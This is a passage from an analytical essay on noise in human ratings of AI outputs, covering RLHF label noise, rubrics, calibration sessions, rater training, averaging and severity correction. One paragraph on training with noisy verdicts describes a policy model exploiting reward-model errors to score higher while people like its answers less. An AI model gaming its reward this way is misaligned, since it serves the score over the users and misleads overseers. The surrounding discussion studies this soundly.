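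The second test used 3,113 pairs of sentences that 100 people each had labelled according to whether one sentence implied or contradicted the other. For the same number of extra labels, choosing the pairs about which the grader was most ignorant removed 15.0 units of error, while choosing those with the highest total uncertainty removed 8.2 (95% interval for the difference: 1.7 to 11.9). But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3. The statistical model treated the grader as about equally reliable on every pair, so its ranking mostly followed the label counts. The test therefore gives good evidence against spending labels on pairs already known to divide people, but only weak evidence that the method can detect ignorance in real graders. The gain was also small, at about 0.05 per chosen pair on a scale from 0 to 2.

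Bachar and colleagues suggest using such a distinction to send cases with missing or ambiguous evidence to senior reviewers, and to update the policy in response to cases it doesn't settle. If raters disagree because nobody has decided whether a model may help with a game about overthrowing a government, deciding once for all such cases would prevent more inconsistency than reviewing each one again.

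### Training on noisy verdicts

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to predict people's preferences from thousands of comparisons, so random errors in the labels partly cancel out here too. But they still make the model's scores less accurate, and a second model trained on those scores can exploit the scoring errors by writing answers that score higher than they should. After a certain point, the scores keep rising while people like the answers less, which is called over-optimisation.

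In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on labels with different amounts of noise. They started from LLaMA 7B, a small language model they had already trained to follow instructions. The labels came from crowdworkers, from a single GPT-4 grader, or from a mixture of 13 simulated annotators whose choices they reversed at random 25% of the time. They measured variance in the same way as *AlpacaEval*. Crowdworkers then compared each trained model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci003.

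| Labels used in training | Variance | Over-optimisation | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes | 55% |
| One GPT-4 grader | 0.10 | No | 50% |
| Noisy simulated annotators | 0.43 | Yes | 43% |
| None (starting model) | – | – | 44% |

The noisy simulated labels produced no improvement over the starting model, while the consistent GPT-4 labels raised the model's win rate by six points. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the gap between 50% and 43% is unlikely to be chance. The calculation for comparing two systems suggests why the added noise was so harmful. Reversing a quarter of the labels halves the margin by which one system is preferred, so when preferences are close to evenly split, a developer needs four times as many labels to detect the same difference.

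However, the two sets of simulated labels differed in more than noise. Some of the 13 annotators used weaker models, and two GPT-4 annotators had instructions to prefer long or short answers. In a further test by Dubois and colleagues, over-optimisation also seemed to appear when they added only random label noise, and it was strongest when they combined the noise with the varied annotators. Noise therefore probably explains part of the gap, but not necessarily all of it.

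The crowdworkers' labels are the best evidence against treating variance as the main problem, because they were much noisier than GPT-4's and still produced the model that people liked most. But crowdworkers also did the final evaluation, so the model could learn their tastes, including a preference for longer answers. That is an advantage if a developer wants to please people like these, but if it wants accurate answers, the 55% partly reflects a bias shared by the training labels and the test. The experiment is also three years old and used a small model, so the effects may differ in size in current systems.

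Newer training methods try to reduce the cost of noise without replacing the raters. Huang and colleagues point out that standard methods treat a 3-to-2 vote like a unanimous one once the majority has decided the label. Their method gives contested pairs less influence on training. It first weights each rater's vote by that rater's estimated reliability, then computes a consistency score s, which is 1 if all the votes go one way and 0 if they are evenly split. The pair's weight in training is

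weight = (tanh(s/λ) + 1)/2

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1, and λ controls how quickly the weight rises with s. For five equally reliable raters, a 3-to-2 vote has an s of only 0.03. With λ = 1, its weight is 0.51, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous vote. Even an evenly split pair has a weight of 0.5, so contested labels always keep at least half the influence of unanimous ones.

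Huang and colleagues report better results than with standard methods. But the weights, like the reliability scores, treat a sincere minority preference as a careless vote, so the model may learn less about questions where users want different things. The method also can't help with datasets that have one label per pair, because a single vote always counts as unanimous.

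## What written rubrics do to disagreement

The argument's last premise is that rubrics, training and averaging do not remove noise cheaply. Rubrics look like the cheapest of the three, because a company can write one and give it to every rater. They seem to work very well when the criteria are factual checks. When the criteria call for judgement, much of the disagreement remains, and some of what a rubric removes from the ratings can reappear as disagreement over what the rubric should say.

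### How a rubric narrows discretion

Take the 356-word answer about gold and silver necklaces. Suppose reviewer A admires its thoroughness and gives it 9 out of 10, while reviewer B finds it bloated and gives it 4. They then score it again with this invented rubric:

| Criterion | Points available | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the choice depends on the person | 3 | 3 | 3 |
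| Names at least three factors to consider | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Makes no false claims about gold or silver | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tells the user how to decide | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is no longer than it needs to be | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The gap has shrunk from five points to two. The reviewers disagree only about length, and the rubric's author made length worth two points, so B can't deduct more than that, however strongly B objects. If the author replaces the last criterion with "has at most 150 words", both reviewers must fail the answer on it, and both give it 8. Reviewer A still thinks the length is fine, but that opinion no longer affects the score.

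Examples narrow discretion further. The author could attach one answer that is short enough and one that is not, so that reviewers compare the new answer with those rather than with their own idea of a reasonable length. Examples may help some raters more than others. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Wu and Quinn (2017) in which concrete examples made raters more accurate specifically when they lacked relevant knowledge.

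Splitting a verdict into separate criteria also lets errors average out. If two raters disagree on 22% of yes-or-no verdicts, scored as 1 or 0, the noise variance of one verdict is half of 22%, or 0.11, and its standard deviation is 0.33. The average of ten such verdicts has a standard deviation of only 0.10 if the errors are independent. They often aren't, because a rater's overall impression can influence every criterion.

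The effect reverses if an output has to meet every criterion to pass. Raters can then agree on most individual criteria and still often disagree on the final verdict. Suppose an output meets all ten criteria, and each rater has a 2% chance of wrongly failing it on each one. Two raters will agree on 96% of the verdicts on individual criteria, but each will pass the output only 82% of the time, and they will agree on the final verdict only 70% of the time.

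### Factual checks and calls for judgement

The highest agreement comes from a benchmark of professional work that depends on reading drawings, maps, scans and charts. In *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently graded one AI-made piece of work for each of 50 tasks. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict on a criterion 99.8% of the time, and chance-corrected agreement was 0.996. Singh and colleagues had expected near-unanimity because the criteria are objective. Each one states the number, tolerance or required field the grader should look for.

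Physicians agreed much less in HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's test of how models handle health conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether a response met a written criterion. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and random labels at that rate would agree about 65% of the time, so chance-corrected agreement was a little under 0.4.

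Borgohain and Mariathas also cite the HealthBench paper for a lower range of agreement, 55% to 75%. That range is hard to reconcile with 22.5% disagreement if both figures describe plain agreement. It may refer to macro F1, a score that gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the "met" ones. Macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes.

Comparing these two studies isn't a controlled test of whether factual criteria raise agreement from about 78% to nearly 100%, because the studies used different raters, tasks and outputs. Singh and colleagues included only criteria with a weight of at least 3 out of 5 and removed some redundant checks that outputs had passed. Each of their criteria was also written for a single task, while HealthBench applied 34 general criteria to thousands of conversations. A general criterion can't include the exact figure that a response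 should contain, so the two sets of criteria differ in how specific they are as well as in how factual they are.

Comparisons within one dataset avoid some of these problems. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the HealthBench criteria as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a value judgement). Physicians disagreed more on the normative ones. They estimate that disagreement would rise from 22.5% for an average criterion to about 26% for one that is one standard deviation more normative. The true effect may be larger, because the three models agreed only moderately on which criteria were normative, and classification errors tend to make a real relationship look weaker.

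Evidence from classrooms supports this. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) compared AI scores with instructors' scores on physics exams and found higher agreement on well-defined skills, such as converting between two forms of a vector, than where graders had to follow a long procedure or interpret the student's reasoning. Borgohain and Mariathas cite Isaacson and Stacy's (2009) review of rubrics in nursing education to support a similar claim, that raters vary more when criteria are vague but more specific wording helps only slightly.

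Even detailed criteria that professionals have worked on for years can leave a lot of disagreement. In field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, chance-corrected agreement on major depression was only 0.28, according to the same analysis.

It is also not always obvious which criteria are factual. A rubric in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) required the body of a blind person's guide cane to have "sections that are a white color". One annotator took the plural to mean at least two white sections, while the rubric's designer had meant any white section. The annotators agreed on 88% of verdicts on this criterion. Their agreement on final labels was 64% for guide canes but 94% for the mridangam, a South Indian drum.

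### What remains when physicians share a rubric

Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explains only about 4% of the variance in whether physicians disagree on a case, and concluded that better rubrics alone would not do much. But 4% of the variance in a yes-or-no outcome can reflect large differences between criteria. With an average disagreement rate of 22.5%, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points between criteria. Physicians would disagree on about 14% of cases for a criterion one standard deviation below average, and on about 31% for a criterion one standard deviation above. If a developer could reduce disagreement on the worse criteria to the level of the better ones, it would fall by about half.

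The rubric leaves a lot of noise in the verdicts, but less than they suggest. They attribute 2.4% of the variance to differences in physicians' severity and 15.8% to the criterion, and treat the remaining 81.8% as pattern and occasion noise. But their model has no term for the response being judged, so the remainder includes real differences in quality between responses. A disagreement rate of 22% implies a noise variance of 0.11, which is about 61% of the total variance of 0.18.

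Differences in the physicians' severity account for only about 4% of this noise. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual pass rates, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Correcting for harsh and lenient raters, which helped some automated essay graders considerably, would do almost nothing here. The physicians differ in how they apply a criterion to a particular response. Since no physician judged the same case twice, we can't tell how much of this variation would persist on another day.

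Missing information seems to matter more than medical uncertainty. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Physicians may recognise when medicine hasn't settled a question and agree on how a response should handle it, but they may each fill in missing facts about a patient differently. The comparison doesn't adjust for which criteria the physicians applied to each group, so differences in criteria may explain part of the gap. Still, it suggests that before rewriting the rubric again, a developer should check whether raters have enough information.

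### The same outputs with and without a rubric

A proper test would give the same outputs to two randomly chosen groups of raters, one with a rubric and one without, and compare their agreement and accuracy. Some studies come close to parts of this design. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed somewhat more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference, which suggests that splitting the judgment raises agreement a little even without detailed criteria.

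Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, compared rubrics with overall preferences directly. Practising lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences on 30 legal tasks, for which language models had written answers at three intended levels of quality. The preferences recovered the intended order substantially better than the rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908. (With three levels, a perfect order gives 1, and swapping two neighbours gives 0.5.)

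This is a serious result against rubrics, because the same pool of experts did both jobs. But the lawyers gave rubric scores as absolute judgements, whereas stating a preference meant comparing answers, which removes most differences in how severely people judge. The preferences may have done better because the lawyers were comparing, not because they had no rubric. Having lawyers compare answers using a rubric would help separate the two explanations. The study also measures how well lawyers recovered an order its designers had built in, so qualities the designers did not vary could not affect the result.

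In *RubricBench* (2026), people comparing answers chose the correct one 92.0% of the time with human-written rubrics, but only 61.0% of the time with rubrics written by a Gemini model. Guessing would give 50%, so people using the model-written rubrics had little ability to recognise the better answer.

The 61% accuracy figure doesn't determine how often people would agree. If their mistakes were independent, two people would agree 52% of the time, but a bad rubric that misled them all in the same way would raise their agreement without making anyone more accurate.

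### Disagreement between rubric writers

A rubric moves decisions from raters to its author. In the necklace example, one author gave length two points out of ten. Suppose another author gives length six points and each of the other criteria one. With the 150-word limit, the long answer gets 4 instead of 8. Reviewers who use the same rubric agree perfectly, but the answer's score still depends on who wrote the rubric.

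In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) had three people with experience grading business school work write rubrics independently. All three saw the same case study, question and model solution. The rubrics averaged 10.7 items, and two rubrics for the same question differed by 3.6 items on average.

The number of items is a crude measure of disagreement. Two rubrics with ten items each could have nothing in common, while a rubric with twelve items could cover the same points as one with six by splitting each in two. But when every item has the same weight, as in Patel and colleagues' automated rubrics, splitting one consideration into three items triples its influence on the score.

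The three graders then used their own rubrics to score the same AI-written answers. Only 46.7% of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other, and in one case the scores ranged from 0% to 100%. These figures come from ten answers and reflect differences both in the rubrics and in how the graders applied them. To separate the two, each grader would also have to score the answers with the others' rubrics.

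Public essay datasets contain a similar conflict between rubrics. Huynh and colleagues used two sets of human ratings for the same school essays. One rubric tells raters to ignore conventions such as spelling and punctuation, while the other scores them separately. Two raters who each follow a different one of these rubrics faithfully can rank the same two essays in opposite orders.

Someone also has to choose the rule for combining the criteria. Patel and colleagues scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two ways, using the same verdicts on the same answers. It scored 88.4% when they counted the share of criteria met, but only 49.6% when they counted the share of answers that met every criterion.

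How an organisation uses rubrics determines whether differences between rubric authors become bias or noise. If one rubric covers all its cases, any mistake by the rubric's author becomes a bias, as with a single automated grader. If a different expert writes the rubric for each task, as in MKA, the differences between experts remain as noise between tasks. Agreement among the people who apply the rubrics doesn't reveal that noise. A second expert reviewed each MKA task, which may catch mistakes, but a reviewer who finds a rubric reasonable might still have written a different one.

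### Consistency and validity

Verdicts are consistent if different raters, or the same raters on different days, reach the same ones. They are valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure. The 150-word limit makes verdicts on length consistent, but their validity depends on whether users dislike answers over 150 words, which agreement between raters cannot establish.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this difference with automated graders. Five language models applied each part of a rubric to sample outputs, and the researchers measured how often the models disagreed on each part. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the most disputed parts, with examples where possible. The researchers did not use human ratings to choose or edit the text. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other parts.

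| Rubric for news summaries | Agreement among graders (alpha) | Rank correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed parts rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other parts rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed parts raised agreement among the graders by 0.069 (95% interval: 0.046 to 0.092). The control did not, so the improvement didn't come simply from adding words or examples. The graders' agreement with human experts did not detectably change (interval: −0.037 to 0.021), though a small gain or a slightly larger loss is possible.

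On the other two datasets, HealthBench and a set of chatbot conversations, neither kind of agreement met the study's criteria for an effect. HealthBench was a weak test because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the cases.

Han and Kim explain the result by noting that disagreement shows where a clause is ambiguous, but not which reading the human experts intended. Suppose half the graders read a clause correctly and half misread it, and the two groups reach opposite verdicts on an output. Half the verdicts are right. If an editor picks one reading by tossing a coin, the graders will then be either all right or all wrong. Agreement rises to 100%, but expected accuracy stays at 50%. To improve accuracy, the editor needs evidence about the intended reading.

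Human ratings can help make a vague rubric more detailed. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) started with vague rubrics, such as one that reserved the middle score for stories with "some complexity". They had a language model reason about each story in several ways and kept only the explanations that ended in the score a person had given. A language model then turned these explanations into a more detailed rubric, which raised agreement among language models and brought their scores closer to people's. The explanations may not match what the people thought, but selecting them by human score still moved the rubric towards the people's standard.

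More detail doesn't help every grader, however. When Huynh and colleagues added context and examples to a rubric for argumentative essays, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores for ideas rose from 0.474 to 0.552, but Llama 3.1's correlation for organisation fell from 0.547 to 0.529. These correlations measure how closely each model matched human raters who used the original rubric throughout, so they don't show how to make people agree with each other.

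None of the three experiments tested the rewritten rubrics on human raters. People might respond differently, because they can ask what a clause means or ignore a reading that seems absurd. But they would face the same coin-toss problem. An organisation that clarifies its rubric should therefore check the new verdicts against a small set of cases it has decided carefully, as well as count how often its raters agree.

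### What a rubric leaves out

Critics object that rubrics can omit what matters most. A rater who strictly follows a rubric can't penalise a fault that its author didn't foresee, so an answer could meet every criterion and still recommend something illegal. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method generally doesn't check answers for false or unsupported claims outside the rubric.

Rubrics can also give a high score to an answer that meets most criteria but contains a serious mistake. A typical MKA task has about 71 criteria with an average weight of about 2.6, so a report that fails one criterion of the highest weight, 5, loses less than 3% of the score, even if the mistake would lead a client to reject it. The developers recorded which criteria depend on others, but the score doesn't use this information. A heavier penalty for critical mistakes would help, although someone would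 have to decide which mistakes are critical.

The best reply is that people without a rubric also leave things out, and do so less predictably. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), investment bankers compared pairs of AI-made files without knowing which model had produced them. When the researchers later asked the bankers about criteria they might have forgotten, many admitted missing critical checks. Some had not looked at whether important spreadsheet values came from formulas or were typed in. A typed-in value looks the same on the page but won't update when an assumption changes. By the test used earlier, these omissions were errors, because the bankers accepted that they should have checked.

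The researchers' questions may have encouraged the bankers to agree that the forgotten criteria mattered. Even so, a list of checks clearly helps with faults that are important, known in advance and easy to overlook, though not with faults missing from the list. A company could get some of the benefits of both a rubric and discretion by having raters complete the rubric and then report any serious problem it doesn't cover. The added discretion would bring back some noise, but only where a rater sees a reason to depart from the rubric.

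The time needed to write rubrics limits how far they can replace judgement in human fallback. For MKA, an expert spent three to eight hours on each task, assembling the files, solving the problem and writing the rubric. That is reasonable for a benchmark that will grade many models on the same 200 tasks. A company that sends a single doubtful answer to a reviewer can't spend hours writing criteria for it first. It has to use a general rubric, like the one in HealthBench, and the reviewer must then decide how the criteria apply to the case.

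## What calibration sessions, training and averaging do

A rubric can't settle in advance how every criterion applies to every answer. Organisations can help raters agree more by having them practise and compare notes, or they can combine or adjust the scores afterwards. The argument's last premise depends on how much noise these methods remove and how much of the raters' time they take.

### How a calibration session works

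Suppose a company has five reviewers who score a chatbot's answers to health questions from 1 to 10. In a calibration session, they first score the same 20 answers alone and in writing. One answer gives the usual adult dose of ibuprofen but doesn't mention that the drug can cause stomach bleeding. Two reviewers give it an 8 and three give it a 4.

Someone then compares all the scores. A reviewer who scores below the others on nearly every answer is simply severe, but the reviewers need to discuss their split over the ibuprofen answer. The two who gave it an 8 explain that the user asked only for the dose, while the other three think that any answer about a dose needs a warning. Neither side has missed a fact, so someone with authority over the standard has to choose. Suppose the company's medical lead decides that an answer can't score more than 5 if it gives a dose without the main risks.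 The lead adds this rule to the instructions, with the ibuprofen answer as an example.

Finally, the reviewers score a second set of 20 answers, again alone. These answers should be new, because reviewers who rescored the ibuprofen answer would remember that it gets at most a 5 and would largely agree even if none of them had understood the rule. A new answer that gives a dose of paracetamol without mentioning liver damage would show whether they can apply the rule to a case they haven't discussed.

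Rescoring disputed answers after a calibration session exaggerates the gain in agreement, even if the reviewers have forgotten the discussion. Suppose two reviewers have the same standards but apply them inconsistently, so they disagree on 30 of 100 pass-or-fail verdicts, and on a different 30 each time. If they judged the 30 disputed answers again, they would agree on about 21 of them without having learned anything. Agreement on these answers would seem to have risen from 0% to 70%.

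New answers have a drawback too, because the second set may be easier than the first. The organiser can allow for this by having half the reviewers score set A before the discussion and set B after it, while the other half do the reverse. If B is easier, the measured gain will be too large for the first group and too small for the second, and averaging the two roughly cancels the errors.

### Before and after a workshop

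*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) reports results from both rounds of a calibration session. The paper studies whether chatbots that offer emotional support encourage people to depend on them. Three experts wrote a scheme for coding each user message and reply, with items such as how directive the reply is and whether its empathy is accurate. Seven graduate trainees in clinical psychology made up to 400 judgements each, attended a workshop on their disagreements, and then judged a different set of cases. The table shows how often they matched the experts' consensus. On 6 of the 20 items, some neighbouring scores counted as a match.

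| Reviewer | First round | Second round | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| 4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| 7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |
| Average of 1–6 | 74.2% | 78.8% | +4.6 |
| Average of all seven | 73.6% | 77.4% | +3.8 |

The project dropped the seventh reviewer and reports an average gain of 4.6 points. Dropping a weak rater is sensible, but any gain from doing so reflects selection rather than training. Average agreement rose by 5.2 points between the first round, with all seven reviewers, and the second, with the six who stayed. Removing the seventh reviewer accounted for 1.4 of those points.

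The workshop may not account for all of the remaining 3.8 points. All seven reviewers attended it, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The number of judgements also implies that each round covered only about five user messages, with five chatbot replies to each. If agreement on one message in the second round was 20 percentage points higher than on its counterpart in the first because the message was easier, that alone would raise the average by 4 points.

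The gain, if real, is useful but modest. Among the six reviewers who stayed, disagreement with the experts fell by a little under a fifth, from 25.8% to 21.2% of judgements. After the workshop, two reviewers still agreed with each other only 75.6% of the time. Agreement with the experts was lowest, at 73.3%, on yes-or-no questions such as whether a reply contains potentially harmful reassurance. Badawi and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of some of these faults, but rare faults normally raise raw agreement, as in the earlier example of safety checks. The questions may require more judgement than their format suggests.

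The onboarding and workshops took 15 hours, and the experts spent another 40 on the manual and their own calibration. The main scoring took 163 hours, so preparation took about a quarter of the time people spent on the evaluation.

### What training changes

Evaluators can also train alone, without a group discussion. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested three short courses of this kind on crowdworkers, who had to say whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by people or by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The correct answers were known, so the study could measure accuracy as well as agreement. Each course was taken by 390 people, and another 390 had no training.

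| Training | What people did first | Pay per person | Accuracy | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $1.25 | 50% | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| Instructions | Read which features of a text are helpful and which mislead | $1.25 | 52% | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Examples | Judged three texts, then saw the answers and explanations | $1.75 | 55% | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Comparison | Looked for the machine's text in three pairs, then saw the answers | $2.25 | 53% | 0.06 to 0.08 |

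Only the examples improved accuracy by more than chance would explain, and the improvement wasn't reliable for any one kind of text. The examples also raised the share of people's stated reasons that concerned a text's content, rather than its grammar or style, from 25% to 50%. But focusing on content evidently didn't help people much in telling who had written the text.

Agreement was a poor guide to which training made raters more accurate. Alpha was highest, at 0.11, among people who judged stories after reading the instructions, but they were right only half the time. People who judged stories after seeing examples had an alpha of 0.06 and were right 57% of the time.

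These courses lasted minutes, and each person then judged only five texts, so longer training might achieve more. The examples course resembles frame-of-reference training, which employers use to teach managers to rate staff. Trainers explain each aspect of performance, show examples at several levels, have the trainees rate them, and then reveal the experts' scores and the reasons for them. Meta-analyses by Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) and Roch and colleagues (2012) found that such training makes ratings more accurate on average. In this research, accuracy usually means closeness to the experts' scores, so successful training also passes on any bias the experts share.

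*Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998) compared how eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters scored overlapping sets of essays from an English placement exam at UCLA, before and after training. Training made raters more consistent with themselves but did not remove the differences between them, so it seems to reduce occasion noise more than level noise. Eckes's survey of earlier research on language exams also found that marked differences in severity remain after training, and it cites work in which such differences persisted in groups of raters over three years.

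Little research has tested how long the benefits of training last. The crowdworkers judged their texts immediately after the course, and the clinical trainees' second round measured the effect of one workshop, not what they retained months later. Working on the same material doesn't seem to be enough to bring raters' scores closer. Zhang and Esposito report that the two reviewers of micro1's interview agent were 0.66 standard deviations apart in their first shared batch in May and 0.68 apart in August. A company could use anchor items to check whether its own training has worn off.

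### Conformity and accuracy

The usual objection to calibration sessions is that discussion makes people agree without making them right. The agreement rate also rises when a junior reviewer gives way to a senior one, or when everybody moves towards whoever speaks first.

Comparing raters with a standard fixed beforehand partly answers the objection. In the study of emotional support, the reviewers moved towards the experts' consensus, not just towards one another. But the experts also wrote the coding scheme and the training materials, so the reviewers may have learned the experts' preferences. The project wanted that, but agreeing with the experts doesn't show that the experts were right about which replies make users dependent.

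Discussion can also correct errors that independent voting leaves in place. Suppose an answer cites a court case that doesn't exist, and each of three reviewers independently has a 30% chance of noticing. A majority notices only 22% of the time. But at least one notices 66% of the time, and in a discussion that person can show the others that the case isn't in the records. Discussion is therefore most useful when reviewers can check a claim. When they disagree about taste, they have no such evidence to settle it, and the most confident or senior reviewer may decide the outcome.

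An organisation can keep much of this benefit by having reviewers record their verdicts before they talk. These first verdicts show how much the reviewers differ before anyone can adjust to fit the group. After the discussion, the reviewers record a second verdict and, if it has changed, the reason. "The case doesn't exist" is a good reason to change a verdict, while "most people gave it a 4" isn't. If the organiser includes some answers with known faults, they can check whether the second verdicts are more accurate or only more alike.

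Keeping the first verdicts independent matters even more if the organisation plans to average them. If the errors of k raters have a correlation of c with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent raters:

k/(1 + (k − 1)c)

If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five raters give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand give only about as much as two. Five reviewers who talk before they score may therefore cost five times as much as one and give little more information.

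### Averaging

Averaging leaves the raters' habits alone and relies on their errors to cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters' scores from r, the reliability of a single rater's score:

reliability of the average = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, so a reliability of 0.40 means that 40% of the variance in scores is real and 60% is noise. Averaging the scores of three independent raters leaves the real variance at 40 and divides the noise variance by three, to 20. The reliability is then 40/(40 + 20), or 0.67. With five raters, the noise variance falls to 12 and the reliability rises to 40/52, or 0.77.

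The returns from adding raters diminish quickly. Going from one rater to three raises reliability by 0.27, but going from three to five adds only 0.10. Reliability reaches 0.87 with ten raters and 0.90 with fourteen. For work like GDPval, where a professional needs over an hour for each comparison, fourteen raters would together spend about two working days on each case.

The extra scores have to come from different people. In the invented table of three raters, noise squared totalled 2.17, of which occasion noise was 0.5. If one rater scores an answer three times, forgetting each score before giving the next, averaging the scores reduces only the occasion noise, and the total falls to 1.83. If three different raters from a pool with this much noise score the answer once each, averaging reduces all three components, and the total falls to 0.72.

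As with automated graders, averaging doesn't remove errors that raters share. It also doesn't help when raters are guessing. The untrained crowdworkers who tried to recognise GPT-3's writing were right half the time, and if their errors were independent, a majority of any odd number of them would be right half the time too. The best training raised their accuracy to 55%, and under the same assumption a majority of five would then be right on only 59% of texts.

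An average can also hide an important disagreement. If two reviewers give an answer 9 and two give it 1 because they disagree about whether it is dangerous, the average is 5, which reflects nobody's opinion. The organisation would do better to find out why the two low scorers thought the answer was dangerous.

### Correcting for severity

Differences in severity are the easiest kind of noise to remove afterwards, but only if raters have scored some of the same answers. If rater A scores half of the answers and rater B the other half, and B's average is a point lower, B may be harsher or may have received worse answers. If both also score a shared set, a difference between their averages on that set can't come from the answers.

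A small overlap is often enough to estimate the severity gap between two raters. With the invented figures, pattern and occasion noise together give one score a variance of 1.5, so the difference between two raters' scores for the same answer has a noise variance of 3. The estimated gap would have a standard error of about 0.8 points with five shared answers and about 0.3 with 30. Not every pair of raters needs to share answers. If A shares answers with B and B shares others with C, A and C can be compared through B, although each link adds some uncertainty.

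Subtracting each rater's average gap works badly near the ends of a scale. If a lenient rater and a severe one both give an excellent answer 7 out of 7, subtracting a point from the lenient rater's score creates a difference where there was none. Many-facet Rasch models avoid this by estimating the chance of each score instead of shifting the scores. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) use almost the same model that Sachdeva and Boudol applied to hateful comments, but theirs measures the quality of an answer instead of hatefulness and has separate thresholds between scores for each rater. It can therefore detect when a rater isn't especially harsh but rarely gives very high or very low scores. Such a rater's outer thresholds are far apart, because an answer has to be exceptionally good or bad to get a score outside the middle.

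*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) explains that under a Rasch model, raters of different severity should give different scores to the same comment, and each only needs to apply the questions consistently. If training makes each rater steadier but leaves some harsher than others, as the essay research found, a Rasch model can adjust for much of the remaining disagreement.

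Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested the method on old OpenAI data, in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles on four seven-point scales. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models. In the raw averages, T5 ranked first among the language models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then a model trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked first and second, ahead of the human-written summaries. They conclude that raw scores misrepresent how the systems compare, and that harsh raters had lowered the scores of one of the human-feedback models.

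The new ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a generally harsh rater would have been harsh on every system, and the effect on the raw comparison should mostly have cancelled out. A simpler statistical model that didn't account for differences between raters also moved one of the human-feedback models from third place to second, so some of the change came from converting the scores to a different scale.

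The researchers also fitted the model separately to each system, because a version that covered all the systems could not produce usable estimates, so a rater's estimated severity could differ from one system to another. If only one rater noticed invented facts in a particular system's summaries, the model could treat that rater's low scores as severity and raise the system's rating. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the results a proof of concept. The severity estimates are still useful for deciding whom to retrain. One rater was unusually harsh and unusually reluctant to leave the middle of the scale.

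Correcting for a reviewer's overall severity may not be enough, even when the estimate is good. The second reviewer at micro1 was much harsher on some criteria than on others, so applying the same correction to all of them would have introduced new errors. Zhang and Esposito therefore recommend estimating severity separately for each criterion, which requires more shared cases.

Correcting for reviewers' severity helps more when severity accounts for more of the noise. In micro1's scores, the batch an interview came from explained 1.4% of the variance, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. Among the HealthBench physicians, severity made up only about 4% of the noise, so there was little to correct.

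### Comparing the costs

The next table applies each method to 1,000 answers, using the noise levels from the earlier table of invented data. For the calibration session, we assume that five reviewers each score two sets of 20 answers and that squared noise falls by 18%, in line with the fall in disagreement after the clinical workshop.

| Method | Noise it mainly reduces | Noise squared afterwards | Judgements needed |
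|---|---|---|---|
| One rater per answer | None | 2.17 | 1,000 |
| Calibration session | Depends on what the session settles | 1.78 | 1,200, plus the meeting |
| Severity correction, with 100 answers scored twice | Level | About 1.5 | 1,100 |
| Same rater three times | Occasion | 1.83 | 3,000 |
| Three raters | Level, pattern and occasion | 0.72 | 3,000 |
| Three raters and severity correction | Level, pattern and occasion | About 0.5 | 3,000 |

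The figures would differ with other raters. The cost of each method also grows differently with the size of the project. A calibration session costs the same whether the raters go on to score a thousand answers or a hundred thousand, though the company has to repeat it when raters join or standards drift. The cost of averaging rises with every answer. The overlap needed for severity correction depends mainly on the number of raters and criteria, so it is a small part of the cost of a large project.

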